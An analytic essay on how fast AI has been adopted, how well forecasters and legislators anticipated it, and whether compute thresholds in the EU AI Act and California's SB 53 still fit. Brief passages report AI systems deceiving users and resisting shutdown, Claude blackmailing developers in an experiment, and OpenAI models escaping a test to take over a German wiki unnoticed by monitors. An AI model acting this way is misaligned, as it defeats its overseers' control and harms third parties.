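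The starting date is also debatable. Counting from GPT-3 or Copilot, which both came before ChatGPT, would give a slower rate of adoption. But people could also buy computers before 1981, and the economists at least treat both technologies alike by counting from the first mass-market product.

Popular comparisons of adoption speed are often less rigorous. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans had used AI tools in the past month, and calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones. The television comparison is between using a mostly free service at least once in a month and owning a set. In the same survey, only 3% of non-users gave price as a reason for not using AI, so price now matters little. Almost half said they hadn't found a use for it.

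### What people believe about everyone else

Firms seem to underestimate how many of their competitors use advanced technology. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added an experiment to a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. They asked each firm what share of similar companies used "robotics and/or artificial intelligence", and about 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions. They compared these estimates with the share of firms of the same size and sector that, in the previous year's survey, had such technology or planned to introduce it by the end of 2024.

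Among firms that had not yet seen the correct figure, 93% guessed too low and 5% too high. The average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the survey figure. That figure was already a year old, so most firms' guesses were too low even for the previous year.

The study may overstate the error. Its question combined AI with robots, which some Italian factories have used for decades, so nobody can tell how far firms misjudged AI alone. The comparison also included planned use. The correct answer depends on the survey, too. The Bank of Italy found that 27% of firms used AI in 2025, while an EU survey that includes smaller firms put the Italian figure at 8.2%. A manager who had read the EU figure would have looked badly misinformed in this experiment. Still, these problems do not easily explain a one-sided error as large as 25 points.

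AI use has recently grown too fast for people to keep up. The share of Italian firms using it rose by about 2 percentage points a year between 2020 and 2024, then by 14 points in a single year. Some firms also keep quiet about their technology to protect an advantage over competitors.

Cullen and colleagues gave half of the firms the correct figure to see whether it changed their plans. The share intending to use robots by 2027 rose by 6.7 percentage points, but plans for AI did not clearly change. Perhaps AI plans had less room to grow, since 52% of the firms not given the figure already intended to use generative AI by then.

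Executives may similarly underestimate how much their own staff use generative AI, but the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use* reports that in late 2024, business leaders estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, whereas 13% of employees said they did. But McKinsey's description of the chart gives 4% as the share of leaders who chose "already" when asked about the timing of such use. If that description is correct, the 4% represents about five of the 118 leaders and is not an estimate of how many employees use AI.

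The employees' figure of 13% is also doubtful. At about the same time, Bick and colleagues found that only 9% of workers used generative AI every working day, even briefly, so 13% are unlikely to have used it for a third of their daily work. Leaders may well have underestimated their staff's use, but probably by less than the reported factor of three.

Students, by contrast, seem to overestimate how many of their peers use AI. In a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed that the average student did, according to KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?*. The researchers suggest that students hide their own use out of shame, or overestimate other people's because they keep seeing ChatGPT on laptop screens.

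A simpler possibility is that the two numbers are consistent. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student uses it, and the 90% who said so were right. The numbers would conflict only if students had estimated that 90% of their classmates used AI, and KQED does not describe the question that way. A separate survey of 98 undergraduates does support the idea that shame keeps some students from admitting they use AI, since some respondents associated admitting it with laziness or feared expulsion. In that case, the 60% would be too low.

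Of these three groups, only the Italian firms clearly misjudged other people's use, and they guessed too low.

### Did businesses predict their own use?

Since 2023, the Census Bureau has also asked businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with the AI use businesses reported six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations.

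According to figures reported by TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

The early error was large as a growth rate but small in absolute terms. Only 3 to 5% of firms used AI in late 2023, so growth of 14% instead of 25% was a difference of about half a percentage point. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that businesses were within 2 percentage points of the outcome on average, which sounds more accurate than it is because so few firms used AI. An error of 2 points is small when a quarter of firms use AI, but large when only one in twenty does.

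Businesses' most recent forecasts of their own AI use look slightly low. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share expecting to use AI within six months ranged from 20% to 23%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. By early October, 24.6% of businesses were using it.

Executives may be underestimating how much their firms will use AI over longer periods. In Yotzov's survey, 69% of firms used AI and 75% expected to use it within three years, a rise of six points. In the UK, the only one of the four countries with an earlier survey, the share had risen by ten points in less than a year. The executives expected growth to slow almost immediately, although some slowing is inevitable as adoption approaches 100%.

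In Pew's February 2026 survey, 21% of US adults who don't use chatbots thought it at least somewhat likely that they would use one within a year. If all of them did, about 10% of US adults would become new users, which is roughly the recent yearly growth in Bick's series. Keeping up that pace would therefore require all of them to follow through, unless some of the people who said they were unlikely to use a chatbot also started.

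### Forecasts of work and revenue

Professional forecasters and AI experts also underestimated how fast use would grow. Todd compares several of their forecasts with the results. Most of the revenue figures are annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks with AI assistance, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
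| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd | $225 billion | not yet known |

Forecasters underestimated the amount of AI-assisted work by a third, but that amount is small and uncertain because it depends on people's recollection of how long they used AI. For late 2024, Bick and colleagues could only estimate that AI assisted between 1 and 7% of work hours. It is clearer that use is growing. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows that more workers are using these tools, and using them more often.

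Revenue is a better test because companies count it in dollars. AI 2027 underestimated the largest company's revenue by about 40%, although overall progress was slower than it predicted. Few critics would have expected its revenue forecast to be too low. Total revenue also reached the forecast level at least five months earlier than superforecasters had predicted.

Todd may be the exception. If the total consists mainly of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, it would have to more than double between July and December to reach his forecast of $225 billion. He says this is the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic, though his range included lower figures.

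Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users. Bick's series shows the share of adults using AI rising by about ten percentage points a year, so most of the revenue growth must have come from people and companies each spending more, such as programmers who run agents all day. A forecaster who looked only at the number of new users would have predicted much less revenue.

### Why hasn't it shown up in output and jobs?

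Despite fast uptake, the measured effect on the economy is small. In Yotzov's survey, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. The average reported gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. Firms without AI gave some of these answers, but not most. Even if every firm that reported a productivity effect used AI, 84% of AI users saw none (1 − 11/69).

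Simple arithmetic makes this less puzzling. Bick and colleagues asked workers in 2024 how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. Users saved 5.4% of their working time on average, and about 26% of workers were users:

0.26 × 5.4% = 1.4% of all working time

They used a standard model of the economy to estimate that this could raise productivity by 1.1%. That is at the high end of the gain to expect, because workers may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something other than extra work. Annual revenue of $100 billion, some of it from customers abroad, is also small relative to the US economy, at about 0.3% of roughly $30 trillion.

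An average near zero can still hide losses for some people. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of US payrolls that found significant falls in employment among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, but no overall effect. Other research found less demand for freelancers whose work AI could replace.

Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technologies take a long time to change an economy supported the same forecast. But many of the people who were right about the economy expected AI to improve and sell more slowly than it did, so some of them may have been right partly because of that mistake. Todd came closest to getting both right, forecasting very high AI revenue while also writing that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

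Economists' long-range forecasts are too far apart for all of them to be right. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years, and one by Briggs and Kodnani that it could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. So far, the executives' 0.29% over three years is much closer to Acemoglu's pace. However, the two estimates use different measures of productivity, and large gains may come only after firms reorganise their work.

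Executives expect the next three years to be very different from the last three. The table compares their average forecasts for their own firms with those of about 3,000 US employees who answered the same questions.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives, four countries | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

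These averages are less precise than they look because executives chose from five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every "large" effect, meaning more than 5%, as 7.5%. For productivity, 60% of firms expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. If the large gains averaged 15% instead of 7.5%, the overall average would rise from 1.4% to about 2.3%.

The executives' predictions deserve some trust because their one-year forecasts of their own sales and hiring have been accurate for years, and because they decide whom to hire. But their views are still changing quickly. In early 2025, a group of UK firms expected AI to cut employment by 0.8%. By the end of the year, the same group expected a cut of 1.4%.

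It will be hard to tell in 2028 who was right, because firms won't know how many people they would have employed without AI. The UK executives expect about two-thirds of the reduction in employment to come from hiring fewer people, and no one records the hires a firm doesn't make.

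## How well do legislators and officials understand the technology?

Although American policymakers use AI far more often than most workers do, there is little direct evidence of how well they understand it. Pew and the Searchlight Institute have asked the American public factual questions about generative AI, but nobody appears to have published a similar study of legislators or officials. The existing evidence covers how they rate their own knowledge, how they use AI, what they say in public and what they ask in hearings.

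### The nearest things to a test

Politicians rarely answer surveys. *Knowledge is Power* reports on a 2023 survey of members of Europe's national parliaments and the EU Parliament that only 3% answered. They would have even less reason to take a quiz that might embarrass them. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its MPs and staff and found uneven knowledge of AI, according to the IPU, a global organisation of parliaments. But the survey was meant to help plan training, and such surveys usually ask people to rate their own skills, so it may not have tested what they knew.

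*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's meetings with UK parliamentarians and their staff for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. She reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. This would presumably also surprise the third of US adults who thought that programmers write down a chatbot's rules.

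She also quotes an American advocate who, in February 2025, met a member of Congress who did not know that people can't simply read a language model's inner workings. Two months later, the director of a member's district office asked the same advocate for material to help explain what a data centre is.

These stories show that such gaps existed, but not how common they were. Neither writer reports how many politicians already knew these things, and both have an interest in showing that politicians need briefings.

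The MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions, and had to add safeguards after journalists got some unusual responses from it, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. He had misjudged what the chatbot might say, as have many companies with far more technical staff.

### How politicians rate themselves

Members of Congress who spoke to Fox News rated their own knowledge of AI as middling, Raasch reports. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who had read a couple of books on AI, gave himself five out of ten, and another member said "maybe a five or six". Everyone interviewed thought Congress needed to learn more.

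In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. The table combines results from Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) with others that Carter gives in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

| Topic | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I understand AI's implications for citizens and society | 23% | – |
| I am optimistic rather than pessimistic about AI | 44% | 27% |
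| AI is developing too fast | 45% | 22% |
| Existing regulators have the skills to regulate AI | 6% | 69% |

The 23% represents about 25 MPs, and chance alone could move it by 7 or 8 percentage points. A higher figure might not have been better, because experts disagreed about AI's implications for society in 2023, and a well-informed MP could honestly have said that they did not understand them. Among the public, confidence has been a poor guide to tested knowledge, and there is no reason to think politicians are different. Appraise does not appear to have repeated the survey, so it is unclear whether MPs feel better informed three years later.

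For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey to 7,355 American state legislators and got answers from 129 legislative offices, less than 2%. Their only question about knowledge was how much respondents had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot".

In the same survey, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. They answered in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the questionnaire had just defined AI for them with examples such as spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving cars. They were judging the urgency of regulating those technologies, so their answers don't show that anyone expected chatbots.

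Research on local officials has also focused on attitudes. One survey that Jacobson and her colleagues cite found support in both parties for using AI to plan for natural disasters. Another, published in January 2025, tracked how local policymakers' views of AI were changing and called for more training and resources.

### Policymakers as users

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and government agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that six in ten used AI at least once a day in 2026. In Gallup's survey that spring, 13% of all US employees, many of whom don't have desk jobs, used it daily at work. Policymakers used AI mostly for background research (42%) and writing and editing (40%). The share who said AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

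Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to avoid it altogether in their daily work (5% to 13%). Axios suggests that this gap could affect how lawmakers understand the technology, but in the Searchlight survey of the public, frequent users were no better than anyone else at explaining how a chatbot produces an answer. The party gap may partly reflect different jobs, since Penta's sample included both congressional offices and a Republican administration.

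Politicians' heavy use of chatbots makes it harder to judge what they know from what they say. Members of Congress and their staff use chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, with little oversight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Researchers in Sweden and Scotland ran AI detectors on 4,209 UK parliamentary statements. Youboox's *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reports that about 15% of those from 2026 contained AI-written text. Detectors make mistakes, and speeches were already weak evidence of what a politician understood, because a speechwriter may have written them.

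### Scoring every member of Congress

One analyst spent about $300 trying to measure the views of every member of the US Congress from their public statements. The analyst used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with web search, to look for everything each member had said about AI. The analyst then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to score members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

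About 20 of the 535 voting members of Congress, or roughly 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties, with no clear link to ideology. Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, or 28%.

It would be easy to read those 151 as members who don't understand AI. But members of Congress specialise, and someone who works mainly on farming or veterans' benefits may leave AI to colleagues. Some may consider AGI a politically risky subject, and Claude may have missed statements that weren't easy to find online. A made-up example shows how little silence need mean. Suppose that 20% of members understand AI well, and that 80% of those have said something substantial about it, compared with 70% of the rest. The share of silent members would be

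0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 28%

which matches the real figure. The share of silent members who understand AI well would be

0.04 / 0.28 = 14%

Learning that a member had said nothing would therefore lower the estimate only from 20% to 14%.

The scores for members who did speak are noisy. The analyst spot-checked them and found that almost all the quotes were genuine, but some of the scores are still doubtful. Representative Eric Burlison is listed as taking AGI seriously because he said that AI is likely to be among "the most consequential technology transformations of the century". This statement doesn't mention AGI, and it is close to the average view of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who rate AI as about as consequential as electricity. Another member is listed partly because he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a third on the basis of very few statements.

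Taking AGI seriously is also different from understanding AI. The analyst noted that three of the members most concerned about safety had technical backgrounds, and concluded that those who know the technology fear it. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. But the analyst looked for technical backgrounds among people who were already worried, and that list does not include Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative with a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

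It would be better to check the same quotes against events. Lieu, for example, said in July 2025 that "we are now entering the era of AI agents". He was right, and well ahead of the public. Seven months later, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named agents as the first type of AI that came to mind.

### What legislators ask in hearings

In 2023 the Senate held a series of AI Insight Forums with technology executives, academics, trade unions and campaigners. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes senators asking the executives what rules they could accept, which leaves out the other participants. The forums took place behind closed doors, so there is no full public record of the questions.

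By June 2025, some members of the House were asking about much more advanced systems. At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI, and whether an independent AGI could result. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* judged that these questions came from people who "seem to actually understand the technology", and such a hearing would, in its view, have been unthinkable months earlier.

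The hearing shows that members had learned new concepts, but Transformer's conclusion is too generous. Tokuda was responding to written testimony from the witness Mark Beall, which called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, so her question shows that she or her staff had read it. Transformer also chose the most striking excerpts, and the committee's members follow technology and security more closely than most legislators. Transformer admitted that its optimism might be wishful thinking, since Washington had seemed to start taking AI seriously once before, in spring 2023.

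In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. Members asked about a wide range of subjects, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. One member worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive government data, and another that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces use lethal force. Several brought up the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", and Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

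Legislators' practical questions about AI may reveal more about their understanding than their existential ones do. A member who worries about workers pasting secret documents into a chatbot has to know that the text may go to a company's servers, while someone who knows AI only from films can ask whether it will destroy us. Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights introduced an AI safety researcher by quoting Stephen Hawking on machines that redesign themselves, and asked what this would mean for the human race. The question is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable before anyone had built a large language model.

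In September 2026, senators took up an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test, reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then taken over a German wiki for two months. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach. No AI company was due to speak. The choice of speakers shows what Sanders wanted his colleagues to hear, but it isn't evidence of how well they understood it.

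Questions in Congress have clearly become more specific since 2023. Part of the reason must be that legislators have learned more about the technology, but they also had far more to ask about. In 2023, for example, nobody could have asked why a company's agents had taken over a wiki, because that had not yet happened.

### Where legislators get their information

Most legislators depend on a few staff members who cover many subjects. García Martínez says a typical British parliamentarian has a team of two to five people. In Washington, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes him and notes that state legislators alone introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026.

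The shortage of expertise is older than generative AI. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81% of senior congressional staff said access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with the access they had.

Fellowships and training programmes bring in some outside knowledge. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff, and Stanford University runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff. Critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry.

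Some governments also employ their own experts:

| Body | Works for | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | US Congress | About 750 reports in 23 years |
| Science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, since 2019 | US Congress | More than 100 staff, up from 49 |
| Germany's equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment | German parliament | A study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch |
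| AI Security Institute | UK government | Specialists who test advanced models |

Committee leaders in Congress could request a report from the Office of Technology Assessment, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. Congress closed the office in the 1990s during a Republican drive for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for bringing it back, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

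A revived Office of Technology Assessment would have trouble keeping up with AI. The German study was fast for a parliamentary report, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before the study came out. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, a report that takes six months will describe models with a little over half the time horizon of the newest ones. The UK institute avoids some of this delay by testing models itself, and the government has exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for staff. Unlike the original office, though, it works for ministers rather than legislators.

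Better information also has to reach people who will use it. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, sent about 7,300 state legislators randomly chosen versions of an email about AI. Compared with an email that only introduced the think tank behind the campaign, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment measured interest, not understanding. Well-resourced legislatures engaged more, although Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, argue that legislatures with fewer resources probably needed the information most.

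### Do company briefings fill the gap?

Transformer argues that company-sponsored briefings make up for Congress's lack of technical expertise. Its main evidence is what companies spent on lobbying in 2025: $26 million by Meta, $16.5 million by Google, and $6 million by Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the annual cost of the Office of Technology Assessment in today's money. Companies also employ many of the people who understand AI best, at salaries that Congress can't match.

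But lobbying budgets don't show where legislators learned what they know. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, and nobody seems to have counted company briefings or asked staff who explained the technology to them. Other groups also brief legislators. García Martínez alone gave 140 introductory briefings in about a year and a half, and more than 100 UK parliamentarians have supported her group's statement on extinction risk. When Jacobson and her colleagues asked state legislators whom policymakers should listen to on AI, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven groups on average, and Republicans ranked them third, though Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

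Policymakers also consult chatbots, which Penta found to be about as common a source as experts or web searches. AI companies make these chatbots, but a chatbot's answer isn't the same as a lobbyist's briefing.

The claim is therefore plausible for Congress but unproven. How much it matters depends on the subject. Companies know their own models best, and over the past two years their leaders have judged the near-term pace of progress better than most outside forecasters. A legislator who listened only to them might have a fairly accurate idea of what AI could soon do, but would get less reliable advice on how to regulate it. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but earns its revenue from selling chips, so it has an obvious interest in the rules on chip sales.

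Companies also can't brief legislators on problems they have missed. The Next Web reports that no monitoring system caught the takeover of the German wiki. Two outside researchers found it by searching the internet.

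## What did laws and official plans assume about timing, and were they right?

Laws and government plans rarely contain explicit forecasts, but their drafters have to assume something about what AI will be like when the rules apply. For example, a rule for models above a certain size works only if the models its drafters worry about turn out to be that large. Anyone can compare these assumptions with what happened.

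### An AI law that began without general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and assessing credit. It placed few or no new duties on most other systems.

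This approach assumed that a developer knows what a system is for when selling it. That is true of exam-marking software, but a large language model can mark exams, screen job applicants or write poems, depending on what the user asks for. GPT-3 was already nearly 11 months old when the Commission published its proposal, so the drafters had underrated an existing technology as well as failing to predict a new one. They did foresee some effects of generative AI. Their text required that people be told when they were talking to a machine, and that anyone publishing a deepfake label it.

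The EU's governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The governments had begun discussing such models in November 2021. On 6 December 2022 they agreed a negotiating position that covered these models. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, far too recently to have been the cause. It had more influence on the Parliament, which wrote its own, more demanding rules in 2023.

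Under the final Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the Commission can add a model below this threshold based on other factors, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without the full legislative process.

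In 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices in the 2024 text | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
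| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules that the Commission left out of its proposal therefore started on time, while the high-risk rules at the centre of the proposal will start more than six and a half years after it. The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because the EU's own institutions worked more slowly than it had expected, not because of technical progress. Companies that follow official European standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but those standards weren't ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

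Critics disagree about what the delay achieved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing this. The extra time helps companies that are waiting for a standard, but it doesn't settle whether a list of intended uses is still a good way to regulate systems that can do almost any office task.

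Even the EU's general-purpose AI rules, which started on time, took effect more than 51 months after the original proposal. The time horizon, a rough measure of the length of task AI can handle, was about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and more than two hours for GPT-5, which came out in the month the rules took effect. It grew something like a thousandfold while the EU negotiated and phased in the law.

### Why regulators count operations

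For a typical language model, the number of operations in pre-training is about

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25.

A threshold of this kind is practical because a developer can work out the number before training starts, and no one has to agree on how to test for danger. Training runs above the threshold also cost so much that small companies and universities are exempt in practice. Its weakness is that it assumes the most capable models will be the ones that took the most computing power to train.

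President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. Because the number of operations was an imperfect measure, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences and let the Secretary of Commerce revise both numbers.

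The order lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. His own Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models" and relies on voluntary oversight.

By then California had copied the number in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, were also meant only for large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

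Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. His forecast was good, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold.

### Most Claude models fell below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid improvements in algorithms, which mean that the same amount of computation now produces a more capable model.

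The statement says "most", so it is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, being above the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The disclosure therefore shows that some, but not necessarily all, frontier models were below the threshold lawmakers had set to identify them, only about a year after California adopted it.

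According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that because the rules relied only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, they didn't cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test. This is a competitor's account, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. If he is right, the law didn't cover the kind of event its supporters worried about.

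A simple calculation shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. Suppose that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g each year. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations when the threshold was set will need, t years later,

10^26 / g^t

If g is 3, an illustrative value, after three years the same ability takes 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, operations. That is below both the EU and American thresholds. Lowering a threshold tenfold would keep the ability covered for only about two more years, because 3^2.1 is roughly 10.

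Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has argued for lowering it to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient. The proposal suggests that the EU's threshold has held up better than the American one, although some critics had thought the EU's was too low.

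David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that 10^25 would catch too many companies. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that a draft federal bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The cost of a training run gives some idea of whether he is right. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^25 operations take

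10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds

or about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million. A run of 10^26 would cost $140 million. Many well-funded start-ups could afford the smaller run, and more will as chips improve, but most software companies never train a large model at all. Sacks is right about the direction and probably exaggerates the scale.

One remedy is to regulate by the size of the company as well as the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would set requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That would spare start-ups, but it assumes that small companies won't build dangerous models. In a finding in SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller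 companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

Proposals for international agreements rest on the same assumption. Several rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, on the theory that nobody could train a dangerous model elsewhere. If frontier models need less computation than outsiders thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to train a dangerous one, as backslashN fears.

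Legislators could hardly have known how much computation Anthropic used, because AI companies keep these figures secret from their competitors. But legislators knew that algorithms were improving and still wrote a fixed number into the statute.

### Would another number work better?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies use pre-training loss, the average prediction error that pre-training minimises, to decide when to slow down. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of computing operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as in computing power.

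But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan's figures show how much difference that stage can make. The index in these figures is Anthropic's own summary of various capability tests.

| Models | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
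|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 130, 133 and 140 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | better than o3's | 137 |
| OpenAI's o3 | worse than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A regulator who looked only at loss would have treated the three Sonnet models as equals and GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3. The tests used different settings for different models, so small differences in the scores mean little. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

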